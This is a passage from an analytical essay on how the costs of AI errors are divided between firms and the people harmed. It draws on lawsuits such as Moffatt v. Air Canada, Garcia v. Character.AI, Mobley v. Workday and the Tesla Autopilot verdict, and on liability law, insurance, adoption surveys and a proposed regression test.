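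Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people, and that the correct information was on a page the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal said that the chatbot is part of the website, and that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so a company that does produce its terms might still avoid liability.

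Air Canada bore all of Moffatt's loss, but that may have been only a small part of the harm its chatbot caused. Moffatt emailed the airline for months, didn't take up its offer of a $200 coupon and argued the case without a lawyer. The decision came 15 months after the flights. If ten passengers had each lost $650.88 through the same wrong answer and only Moffatt had persisted, the airline would have paid $812.02 against a total loss of $6,508.80, or about 12 per cent.

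Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that companies should be liable for AI agents just as they are for employees, because otherwise they have a reason to replace people with less reliable machines. Suppose a human adviser costs a firm $10 per customer and makes errors that cost customers $2, while a chatbot costs $9 and makes errors that cost them $5. If the firm pays for the errors of both, the adviser costs it $12 and the chatbot $14, so it keeps the adviser. If it pays only for the adviser's errors, the chatbot costs it just $9, so it switches. An exemption for AI would therefore speed up deployment in tasks where AI does more harm than the people it replaces.

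### Chatbots that harm their users

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that a chatbot playing a television character had encouraged him to kill himself. Her claims included negligence and strict product liability.

The companies replied that product liability doesn't apply to the app because it is a service, and that the US constitution protects the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas in its conversations. She also declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The ruling was procedural, so it didn't decide what had happened or who owed anything.

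JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed the case in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement. The companies also agreed to settle related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the harm they paid for. Character.AI had meanwhile added parental controls and barred under-18s from open-ended chat. The lawsuits may have prompted these changes, which would support CARE, but the company was also under heavy public pressure.

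Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI on a similar theory of product liability and negligence, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Plaintiffs in such cases can allege that a system was badly designed, lacked adequate safeguards or came without a warning about its limits. These claims may become easier to win as the industry adopts firmer standards, because conduct that counts as reasonable care today could then be judged negligent. Florida's case is pending, but if the state wins a penalty, OpenAI will bear a larger share of the cost of errors even if the injured users get nothing.

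### Job applicants and Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how hard it is to make anyone pay for errors in the automated screening of job applicants. Workday develops and sells hiring software, which employers deploy. Applicants are suing Workday, alleging that its tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability.

In July 2024 the court ruled that the applicants could sue Workday as the employers' agent. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains that, on the facts alleged, employers had delegated a traditional hiring function to the software, including the power to reject people. In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants over 40 pursue the age claim together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Judge Rita Lin thought they shared one critical question,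 whether Workday's system disadvantages older applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 claims under California law also survived, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, though this ruling, like the other two, was procedural.

Workday now wants to break up the group of applicants suing it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises the company's filings of 10 November. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject. It also says that, for most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them. It adds that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from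 nearly 500 that hadn't.

Workday offers that comparison as a sign that its software did no harm. One would also expect it if applicants can't tell whether software played a part in their rejection. Either way, an applicant who can't find out has little chance of recovering anything. The data that the applicants obtained from Workday doesn't include their ages, so their own expert could not analyse age discrimination. A hearing on the group's future is due on 9 March 2027.

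Workday's share of the cost may depend more on whether people can sue as a group than on the wording of discrimination law. In Shavell's example, nobody spends $200 on a lawsuit to recover $100. But 15,000 people who have each lost $100 together have $1.5 million at stake, which is enough to pay for lawyers and statistical experts. If the judge makes them sue separately, most will probably drop their claims, even strong ones.

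### Statutes on both sides of the Atlantic

American internet companies have a defence that could stop many claims before a court considers fault. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars anyone from treating them as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". The act defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

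That definition makes it uncertain how far the act covers AI output. The act protects a search engine that links to a false newspaper report, but one whose AI merges two accurate reports into a false sentence has arguably helped create the falsehood, which is close to the Munich court's reasoning. A summary that faithfully rewords one website's lie falls between these cases and could be argued either way. The defence also doesn't obviously apply to systems that reject applicants or set prices, since the complaint there is about a decision.

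Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who built, changed or used an AI system from blaming the AI for the harm, PYMNTS reports. This rules out a defence like Air Canada's, but victims must still prove the rest of their case.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for damage, including physical harm, caused by defects. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

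Suppose a private clinic uses AI software to set drug doses, and a wrong dose causes a patient €200,000 of harm. The patient can sue the clinic, but under a negligence rule the claim fails if the clinic took reasonable care. Under the directive, the patient can also sue the software's developer and only has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss, and companies can't claim under it. Wolf River, the Munich publisher, Moffatt and Workday's applicants would get nothing from it. Under its preamble, information is not a product, so it is unclear whether a chatbot's bad advice counts as a defect. The directive will therefore raise developers' share of the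 cost of errors most for machines and medical software.

The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of the remaining losses. It would have let courts presume a link between a firm's fault and an AI system's output, and order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of other kinds of harm still rely on national law, so the German cases depend on rules about reputation that are much older than AI.

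### What providers promise their customers

If the patient wins against the clinic, the clinic may try to recover the damages from the developer, but their contract will probably block most of that claim. A common clause limits the developer's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous year. If the clinic paid €6,000, it can recover at most that much of the €200,000, or 3 per cent.

Consumers get less protection. In its December 2024 terms, OpenAI told users not to treat ChatGPT's output as their sole source of truth, and capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was larger. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms had the same $100 minimum but counted only six months of payments. Google's general terms for American users set the minimum at $200 and counted 12 months. A person who paid $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from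 OpenAI or Google and $120 from Anthropic, even if bad advice had cost them their savings. Consumer law overrides such clauses in some countries.

In 2023 and 2024 all three companies promised to defend paying business customers against claims that AI output infringes someone's copyright. These promises don't extend to the cost of a false answer or a wrong decision. OpenAI's business terms also required customers to cover OpenAI's losses from claims about the applications they built with its models. The providers had a commercial reason to take on the copyright risk, because it could have stopped large companies from buying at all. The harm a customer's chatbot does to other people is less likely to prevent a sale, and the contracts leave that risk with the customer.

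A contract between a vendor and a business doesn't bind consumers or regulators, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, whose analysis PYMNTS summarises. The clinic's patient can therefore sue the developer for the full €200,000, whatever the clinic agreed to. The caps mainly protect developers against claims from their own customers, though third parties who sue still have to prove their case.

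### Whether insurers will cover it

The clinic's last resort is its insurer, but insurers have become wary of covering AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers including WR Berkley and Great American were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. If the clinic's policy has such an exclusion and the clinic can raise only €50,000 of its own, it can pay the patient that plus the €6,000 from the developer, a total of €56,000. The patient bears the other €144,000 unless a claim against the developer succeeds.

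Specialised policies are filling part of the gap. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from malfunctioning AI tools. Some of these policies pay when a system performs worse than the insurer expected. They are less useful when a system that is performing as expected makes an occasional harmful mistake.

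Supporters of AI insurance hope it will reduce harm as well as pay for it. An insurer that has to pay for errors will want to test a system first and charge careless firms more, so the firm pays for risk every year even if no victim sues. Sceptics reply that insurers have too few past claims to set a fair price, and that many customers use the same model, so their systems could all fail together. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a 1 per cent chance per year of a €200,000 claim. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or €2 million, and will rarely pay more than twice that. If all the errors come from one fault in a shared model, the insurer pays nothing in most years and €200 million in one year in a hundred. The average cost is the same, but in the second case the insurer needs far more capital and may reasonably decline to sell the policy.

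An insurance exclusion for AI errors affects rich and poor firms differently. A hospital chain that loses its cover must pay for errors itself, so it has more reason to be careful or to wait. A small firm with few assets can't pay, so its victims bear the loss.

### The case against heavier liability

Legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, objects that courts see the person an AI system has harmed but not the many people it has helped, so strict liability could deter systems that do far more good than harm. The economic argument is sound when a firm can't charge for most of the benefit. Suppose a free medical chatbot earns its maker $5 per user, gives each user $20 of benefit, and causes $10 of harm per user. Society gains $15 per user, but a firm that had to pay for all the harm would lose $5 per user and shut the service down.

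The AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that a final ruling denying speech protection to chatbot output would deter developers. Goldman writes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that lawsuits could extinguish the AI industry, but also that early rulings like Conway's may be giving plaintiffs false hope. Grünecker warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own statement would encourage providers to suppress too much. A search engine operator that fears lawsuits might refuse to summarise well-founded reports of fraud, which would harm the victims of that fraud.

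Nobody knows how much Google would owe for errors in its search summaries. Schneier calculates that it could be producing 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, assuming that every search produces a summary and a tenth of summaries contain a mistake. That figure is too high because not every search produces a summary. Most of the errors are also harmless. But at that rate, if one error in ten million led to a successful claim for $10,000, Google would owe about $500 million a year. That might lead it to drop summaries for searches about named people and small firms and keep the rest, which would be a good result if errors about those people and firms do the most damage.

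These objections are most convincing for free or cheap services with many grateful users. They are weaker for hiring software, where the employer keeps most of the benefit and can afford to pay for the errors. They also don't justify treating AI more leniently than a human doing the same job.

### Who ends up paying

| Harm | Who bears the loss at first | What can move it to a firm | State of the law |
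|---|---|---|---|
| False statement about a business or person | The victim | Injunctions and claims for damages | Munich ruling not final; Wolf River's claim pending |
| Wrong advice to a customer | The customer | Small claims | Moffatt won on the merits |
| Injury to a user | The user and family | Negligence and product liability | Garcia settled; Florida's suit pending |
| Unfair rejection of a job applicant | The applicant | Discrimination law | Mobley pending |
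| Copyright claim against a business customer | The customer | The provider's contract | Providers promise to pay |

The firm's real share of the cost is probably much lower than the available remedies suggest, because most victims never use them. In medicine, for example, *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) compared hospital records with legal claims in New York and estimated that fewer than 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence sued. Those patients had physical injuries and knew which hospital had treated them. Someone wrongly rejected by a screening tool usually has neither advantage, though group lawsuits could partly make up for that.

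To test whether firms deploy systems earlier when their share of the cost of errors is low, we need to know what they expected to pay at launch. Google brought AI Overviews to Germany in March 2025, 14 months before the Munich court held it responsible for them. The court files don't establish whether Google expected to win such cases, expected to lose but be able to afford the fines, or hadn't thought much about them.

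## Surveys and usage records of where AI is used

Surveys of AI use record which kinds of work people already do with AI, though they don't collect data from firms on who bears the cost of errors. For some kinds of work, the data on AI use helps distinguish the hypothesis from rival explanations.

### Use by occupation and task

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026 about how they used generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request). The survey used O*NET, a US government-sponsored database that lists about 2,000 work activities and rates their importance in each occupation. Each worker gave a job title and then saw the ten most important activities for that occupation. Workers ticked the ones they performed, and AI users also ticked the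 ones AI regularly helped with.

By May 2026, 45 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Use was highest, at 61 per cent, for reading documents to gather technical information and for preparing research reports. Nobody in the sample used it for driving trucks or collecting specimens from patients.

Bick and colleagues compared these rates with "exposure" scores, which are estimates of how much AI could help with a task. The score they examined most closely, published by Eloundou and colleagues in 2024, rests on judgements about whether a language model could at least double a worker's productivity. It explains about half of the variation in use between occupations and 44 per cent of the variation between tasks. Some of the largest gaps between actual and predicted use are in this table:

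| Occupation | Workers using AI | Prediction from exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Information security analysts | 85.4% | 57.3% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% | 52.4% |
| Special education teachers | 70.9% | 38.6% |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% |
| Bank tellers | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Medical secretaries | 16.8% | 61.0% |
| Receptionists | 7.6% | 54.0% |

Capability therefore explains a good deal of where AI is used, and perhaps more than these figures suggest. The scores are based on the abilities of GPT-4, a 2023 model, and Bick and colleagues note that the same method gives notably different scores with newer models. Some of the apparent reluctance to use AI may be due to an outdated estimate of what it can do.

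Whether a worker uses AI for a task depends more on the worker than on the task. The task alone explains about 11 per cent of the variation in use, while the task and the worker's identity together explain 44 per cent. Age, education and sex account for little of the increase. Practice seems to be one cause, since people who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did. AI may spread from one task to the next because workers have learned to use it, regardless of who bears the consequences of its errors.

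### Why medical secretaries use so little AI

The 44-percentage-point gap for medical secretaries is too large to be due to chance. Bick and colleagues left out occupations with fewer than 20 respondents, and even with only 20 secretaries the margin of error would be about 16 points.

The researchers suggest that AI use is low in clerical jobs because workers may have limited technical skills or little to gain from working faster, and may have to follow fixed procedures or protect confidential data. Use was also much lower than predicted for some medical and compliance tasks. Among people who prescribe treatments, 5 per cent used AI to do so, against a prediction of 26 per cent. For checking documents for accuracy or compliance, the rate was 8 per cent, against a prediction of 28 per cent. Equitable Growth's summary of the research, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), describes these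 as tasks "for which privacy rules and the cost of errors loom large".

That explanation is plausible, but the survey didn't measure either privacy rules or the cost of errors. A rule against pasting patients' records into a chatbot applies even if the chatbot never makes a mistake, so it fits a rival explanation, light regulation. The cost of errors supports the hypothesis only if the clinic bears it. If patients bear most of the harm, the hypothesis predicts that clinics will adopt AI readily, and the secretaries' low use of it is evidence against the hypothesis. Giving clinics an AI system approved for confidential records could help separate the two explanations. If secretaries then started using it while liability for errors stayed the same, privacy was probably the main obstacle.

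The cost of errors is a less convincing explanation for clerical work in general, because receptionists have a slightly larger gap than medical secretaries even though most of their mistakes are presumably less serious. Lack of freedom at work may explain both gaps. Bick and colleagues observe that occupations with unexpectedly high use, such as chief executives and special education teachers, tend to let people decide how to do their work. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, found something similar among about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in 2024. Workers in highly exposed occupations were especially likely to use AI if they had a degree, did abstract work or had a say in workplace decisions.

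A survey of workers can also miss the systems that matter most here. If an airline's chatbot answers passengers directly, no customer service representative is using AI, so the survey doesn't record it. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that automated customer service, such as help with payments and bills, was common in traffic through its API, which companies use to build Claude models into their own software. Customer service can therefore use AI heavily even when representatives use it little.

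*Working with AI* (2025), which analysed conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, found that AI was highly applicable to sales and administrative support. But usage records have the opposite weakness to surveys, because a classifier reading a conversation usually has no information about the user's job, as Bick and colleagues point out. One classifier put more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations under editing written material, an activity that O*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4 per cent of workers. It probably put lawyers polishing contracts in the same category as professional editors.

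### What businesses use AI for

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses instead of workers. Between November 2025 and early 2026 it added questions on AI to its regular survey, and about 117,000 businesses replied, a response rate of roughly 10 per cent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI. Of those firms, 52 per cent used it in sales and marketing, 45 per cent in strategy and business development, and 41 per cent in IT. Firms used AI least in distribution, production and sourcing.

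Use has grown slowly since then. The rate was 19.8 per cent in early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed cites a government working paper with a figure of just over 21 per cent for the second quarter of 2026. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because in November 2025 the bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function.

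Sales and marketing fit the hypothesis fairly well, since a customer misled by an exaggerated product description bears some of the loss. They fit the checking explanation just as well, because a manager can read an advertisement in seconds. The low use in production and sourcing also fits the hypothesis, since a firm that orders the wrong parts pays for them. But generative AI is also less capable of physical work, which would lead to low use there as well.

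The use of AI for strategy is harder to reconcile with either account. When a company enters the wrong market, its owners bear much of the loss, and they may not discover the mistake for years. Yet in the survey by Bick and colleagues, 55 per cent of the workers who develop marketing plans or strategies used AI to do so. Perhaps they ask AI for ideas and drafts and make the decisions themselves. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives this some support, since 66 per cent of the firms using AI said it only assisted with tasks and did not replace or create any.

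TechInformed reports that, in OpenAI's records from a sample of 973 organisations using ChatGPT Enterprise, many people used it for legal and tax work but sent relatively few messages about it. People apparently consult AI about matters where errors are expensive, though not very often. Most surveys count both asking for a second opinion and letting a system file the tax return as adoption, although these are very different uses.

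Sector figures also don't settle whether firms adopt AI more slowly when they bear the cost of its errors. About 34 per cent of finance and insurance firms used AI in May 2026, compared with 14 per cent of retailers. Finance firms do far more work with text and numbers, which is enough to explain the difference, even though heavier regulation and the risk of large losses from their own mistakes might have held them back.

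### Software development as a counterexample

Software development is the clearest case of heavy AI use where the deployer bears the consequences of many of the errors. Bick and colleagues found that 79 per cent of software developers and 81 per cent of computer programmers used generative AI at work. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a July survey of 1,106 workers, found that designing computer systems or software had the highest rate of AI use among ten common tasks, at 57 per cent. Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 35 per cent of conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai in February.

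Coding was an early use of AI, even though a software company that ships faulty code pays engineers to repair it and may lose customers. This is evidence against the idea that firms adopt AI first mainly where they bear little of the cost of errors. One reason coding came early is that developers can catch many errors before they harm anyone.

Suppose an AI-written change to a program saves a company $80, and one change in ten contains a fault. A fault that reaches users does $2,000 of damage, half of it to the company. Without testing, the company's expected loss from faults is $100 per change, more than the $80 it saves, so it doesn't use AI. Now suppose that automatic tests catch nine faults in ten, and that each caught fault costs the company $50 to fix. The total expected cost of errors falls from $200 to $24.50 per change, and the company's own expected loss falls to $14.50. The company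 now uses AI, even though its share of the total has risen from 50 to 59 per cent.

The heavy use of AI for coding doesn't refute ORDER, which concerns otherwise similar systems. Coding differs from most other work in its benefits, its plentiful training data and the tests available to check it. The firm also doesn't bear the full cost of errors, since a security flaw can expose the personal data of its customers' customers. But coding is such a large part of AI use that any account of early adoption has to explain it, and a low share of error costs for the firm doesn't explain it.

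Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the tasks businesses most often gave to Claude through the API tended to be the more expensive ones to run. They conclude that the model's capabilities and the value of automating a task matter more to businesses than the price of using the model. This price excludes the cost of the model's errors.

### Work that people can check quickly

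Catalini and colleagues' explanation, based on how easily output can be checked, fits coding better because a developer can run a program and see whether it works, although subtle faults take longer to find.

Record keeping also fits this explanation. It had the lowest rate of AI use in Epoch AI's survey, at 25 per cent, and a wrong entry can go unnoticed until somebody needs the record. Epoch AI also found that workers used 66 per cent of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. The outputs may have been good, or workers may have read them carelessly, so how much they edited is a poor measure of how carefully they checked.

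The table compares the two accounts across several kinds of work. Its survey results are measurements, but its entries on checking and payment are judgements.

| Work | AI use | Quick to check? | Who pays for errors? | Which account it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 79% of software developers | Often | Mostly the firm | Cheap checking |
| Sales and marketing | 52% of firms using AI | Usually | The firm and its customers | Both |
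| Strategy | 45% of firms using AI | No | Mostly the firm | Neither |
| Checking documents for compliance | 8% of workers who do it | No | Often the firm | Both |
| Screening job applicants | No separate figure | No | Mostly the applicants | Low firm's share, if use came early |

Data on screening applicants would be the most informative, because the two accounts disagree there. The Census Bureau asked about human resources, which wasn't among the three business functions where AI use was most common. That is slight evidence against the hypothesis, but human resources also includes writing job advertisements and answering staff questions, so even an exact figure would reveal little about screening.

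Catalini and colleagues expect the pattern to change as AI agents take on longer tasks, because people will be unable to check all of the work but competition will still push firms to deploy the agents. They call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "runaway risk zone". For that period, their account is consistent with the hypothesis that firms will deploy systems whose errors fall on others. Evidence from the first years of chatbots may therefore favour the checking explanation without showing that it will continue to hold.

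Anthropic's own staff may already have reached this later stage. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic is a very unusual company and sells these agents, but it also bears many of the losses from their mistakes in its own work. Its staff evidently kept using agents after reading all the output became impractical, so incomplete checking doesn't prove that someone else bears the losses.

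The API data show no steady move towards unsupervised work. Appel and colleagues classed 77 per cent of business use in 2025 as automation, meaning people gave Claude whole tasks with little back-and-forth. Anthropic reported that this share fell sharply between November 2025 and February 2026. But Anthropic (2026) found in its June report that users of its coding tool left more decisions to Claude than chat users did when producing the same kinds of output. Neither measure shows whether anyone checked the results afterwards.

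### High stakes and a high firm's share

Low use of AI in medicine or compliance may reflect the size of the harm from errors, as with the hesitant hospital mentioned earlier, rather than the share of that harm firms have to pay for. Suppose errors in a clinic's booking system cost an average of $4 per appointment, almost all of it through delayed treatment, and the clinic pays 5 per cent, or 20 cents. Errors in its system for ordering supplies cost $1 per order, and the clinic pays all of it. Booking errors then do four times as much harm, but the clinic loses five times as much from ordering errors. If the clinic adopted AI for ordering and avoided it for booking, the size of the harm could explain that choice, but the clinic's share could not.

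*Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) analysed 170 responses to a 2024 online survey. Accuracy was very or extremely important to 67 per cent of respondents when they used AI at work, but to only 33 per cent for personal use. Mistakes at work may do more harm, or people may worry about being blamed for them, but the questions didn't distinguish between these reasons. Respondents may also have had different ideas of what accuracy means.

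O*NET's "consequence of error" score rates how serious the result would usually be if a worker made a mistake that was hard to correct. It could help researchers account for the severity of errors, but no published study of AI adoption appears to use it. Singulariki, an unsigned website, has combined the score with Anthropic's usage data and found recorded AI use in 207 of 438 occupations where serious errors are an important part of the job. That is a useful starting point, but researchers would have to compare these occupations with less risky ones that are equally exposed to AI. The score also applies to whole occupations, so a nurse's paperwork is rated the same as the nurse's injections, and it doesn't show who bears the loss when an error occurs.

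Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, come closer to providing the data needed to test the hypothesis. They divided 923 occupations into 2,087 work activities and had several language models score each activity for technical feasibility and risk. The risk score combines liability, compliance and physical safety. An activity can therefore be rated risky because it could injure many people or because the firm would have to pay, and testing the hypothesis requires separating the two.

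### A regression that would help

A regression estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while the others stay the same. To test ORDER, researchers could take a large number of work tasks and estimate:

*A = β₀ + β₁X + β₂V + β₃E + β₄(s × E) + ε*

*A* is the proportion of firms that have deployed AI for the task by a given date, *X* is the task's exposure to AI, and *V* is the cost of checking an output. *E* is again the error cost, and *s* is the firm's share of it. *ε* covers everything else, such as privacy rules and workers' experience with AI, which researchers should measure separately if they can.

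The capability and checking explanations both predict that adoption rises with exposure and falls with the cost of checking. ORDER predicts that *β₄* is negative. If firms care only about their own losses, *β₃* should be zero, because total harm has no further effect once the regression controls for the firm's share of it. If firms avoid dangerous tasks no matter who bears the harm, *β₃* will be negative.

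Suppose *β₄* is −0.5 percentage points per dollar. For a task with an error cost of $20, raising the firm's share from 10 to 60 per cent would increase its expected payment from $2 to $12 and reduce adoption by 5 percentage points. Comparing this reduction with the effects of exposure and checking costs could show which matters most.

The estimate would be reliable only if the data included enough tasks where the total harm is large but the firm's share is small, or the reverse. In screening applicants, for example, the harm can be large but the employer may pay little of it. If the firm paid most of the cost in every high-stakes task and little in every other, no statistical method could separate the effect of the total harm from the effect of the firm's share. The payment figures would also have to date from before deployment, since a firm that has decided to use AI can rewrite its contracts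 to change who pays.

Bick and colleagues have published adoption rates for individual tasks, although these count workers instead of firms, and exposure scores are available for the same tasks. Researchers could measure the cost of checking AI output by timing people as they look for errors. Data on what firms pay for AI errors would be the hardest to obtain, because most of the records are in private companies' refund accounts, legal settlements and insurance claims.

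## Comparisons of similar systems whose errors fall on different parties

Without the payment data for such a regression, researchers can run a rougher test by comparing how early and how widely two systems spread when they do nearly the same job but leave the losses from errors with different people. ORDER predicts that the system whose errors fall on others comes first.

The two systems in these comparisons usually differ in other ways too, most often in technical difficulty. A system that works alone is harder to build than one that a person can correct, and its owner is also more likely to pay for its mistakes. Famous cases also overrepresent failures, because people write more about an algorithm that lost a lot of money than about one that worked as intended.

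### Driver assistance and driverless taxis

In October 2015, Tesla released Autopilot, which steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car in front. In 2020 it began testing a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), with selected customers. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that FSD requires active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous", so the driver remains responsible. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Waymo is responsible for the crashes its cars cause, since there is no driver to share the blame.

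| System | Who answers for its errors | Public launch | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's supervised systems | Mostly the driver | 2015 (Autopilot) | 1.74 million FSD users |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | Mercedes, while it is on | 2022 | Left out of the revised S-Class in 2026 |
| Waymo | Waymo | 2020 | About 4,000 cars |
| Tesla's taxis without safety staff | Tesla | 2026 | Nearly 2 million miles in total |

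The Tesla figures are for the end of September 2026 and come from *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展* (刘, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. The Waymo figure comes from *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026), which also reports a plan for 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

The dates and the numbers both fit ORDER, but the numbers exaggerate the gap, because Tesla's customers buy their own cars while Waymo pays for its fleet, and a taxi is in use for much more of the day than a private car. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone in September.

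Tesla's own systems are a closer match, because its taxis also run on a version of the FSD software, as InsideEVs notes. 刘 reports that supervised users in nine European Union countries had driven more than 160 million kilometres, about 50 times as far as Tesla's taxis had gone without supervision. The two systems share a company and much of their technology, and the one that leaves the driver responsible is far more widespread.

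Technical difficulty could still explain all of this. Suppose the software makes a mistake once every 10,000 miles that would cause a $50,000 crash, and an attentive driver prevents 99 per cent of these crashes. Crashes would then cost 5 cents a mile with the driver and $5 a mile without. Even a company that paid for every crash in both cases would launch the supervised version first. California's rules also favor that order, because they require special permits for driverless cars but not for driver assistance.

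A better test would keep a person in the driver's seat and change only who pays for crashes. Mercedes-Benz came close with Drive Pilot, which went on sale in Germany in May 2022. It let drivers look away from the road in motorway traffic jams, at first only at speeds up to 60 km/h, and the company said it would accept responsibility for crashes the system caused while it was on. In January 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, reportedly because demand was weak and the equipment was expensive. It instead promoted a system for city streets that drivers must supervise.

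The hypothesis predicts that sequence, although letting the driver look away also makes the system's task harder. The carmaker BYD accepted liability for an easier task when it promised in 2025 to cover losses from its automatic parking in China. Parking errors usually do little more than dent a bumper, so BYD can afford to pay for all of them.

General Motors also had both a driverless taxi service, run by its subsidiary Cruise, and a supervised system for motorways, Super Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise taxi struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and then dragged her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It kept selling Super Cruise. The company cited the time and money needed to expand a taxi service, so liability was at most one of its reasons.

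There is better evidence that liability makes companies take more care. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), researchers at Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Waymo's cars led to two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Waymo, which pays for its crashes, evidently invested in preventing them. It would also have needed a very safe car to win permits and passengers, so liability was not its only reason to invest in safety.

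### What a jury made Tesla pay

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed one third party, Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured another, her boyfriend Dillon Angulo.

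Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

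The jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million. Punitive damages raised Tesla's share from a third of that to 188 per cent. Paying more than the loss in one case can make up for cases in which the firm pays nothing. If there had been five such crashes and only this one had cost Tesla anything, Tesla would have paid 38 per cent of the total loss.

Tesla may never pay the full sum. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation, because they believe excessive damages deter useful innovation.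 The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that a jury that mainly blamed the driver had no basis for punishing Tesla.

The verdict came almost ten years after Tesla launched Autopilot, so it is weak evidence of what the company expected to pay at the start. It did not visibly slow the supervised business either, since the number of FSD users grew by 67 per cent in the year to September 2026. Tesla buyers who say the company misled them about self-driving will now find it harder to sue, because the Ninth Circuit has undone their class action, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*.

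Customers' own cars may soon provide a cleaner test. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reports that Tesla has promised to let these cars drive unsupervised in 2027. If the software is good enough by then but Tesla withholds it until owners agree to bear the losses from its errors, technical difficulty will be a poor explanation for the delay.

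### The person who takes the blame

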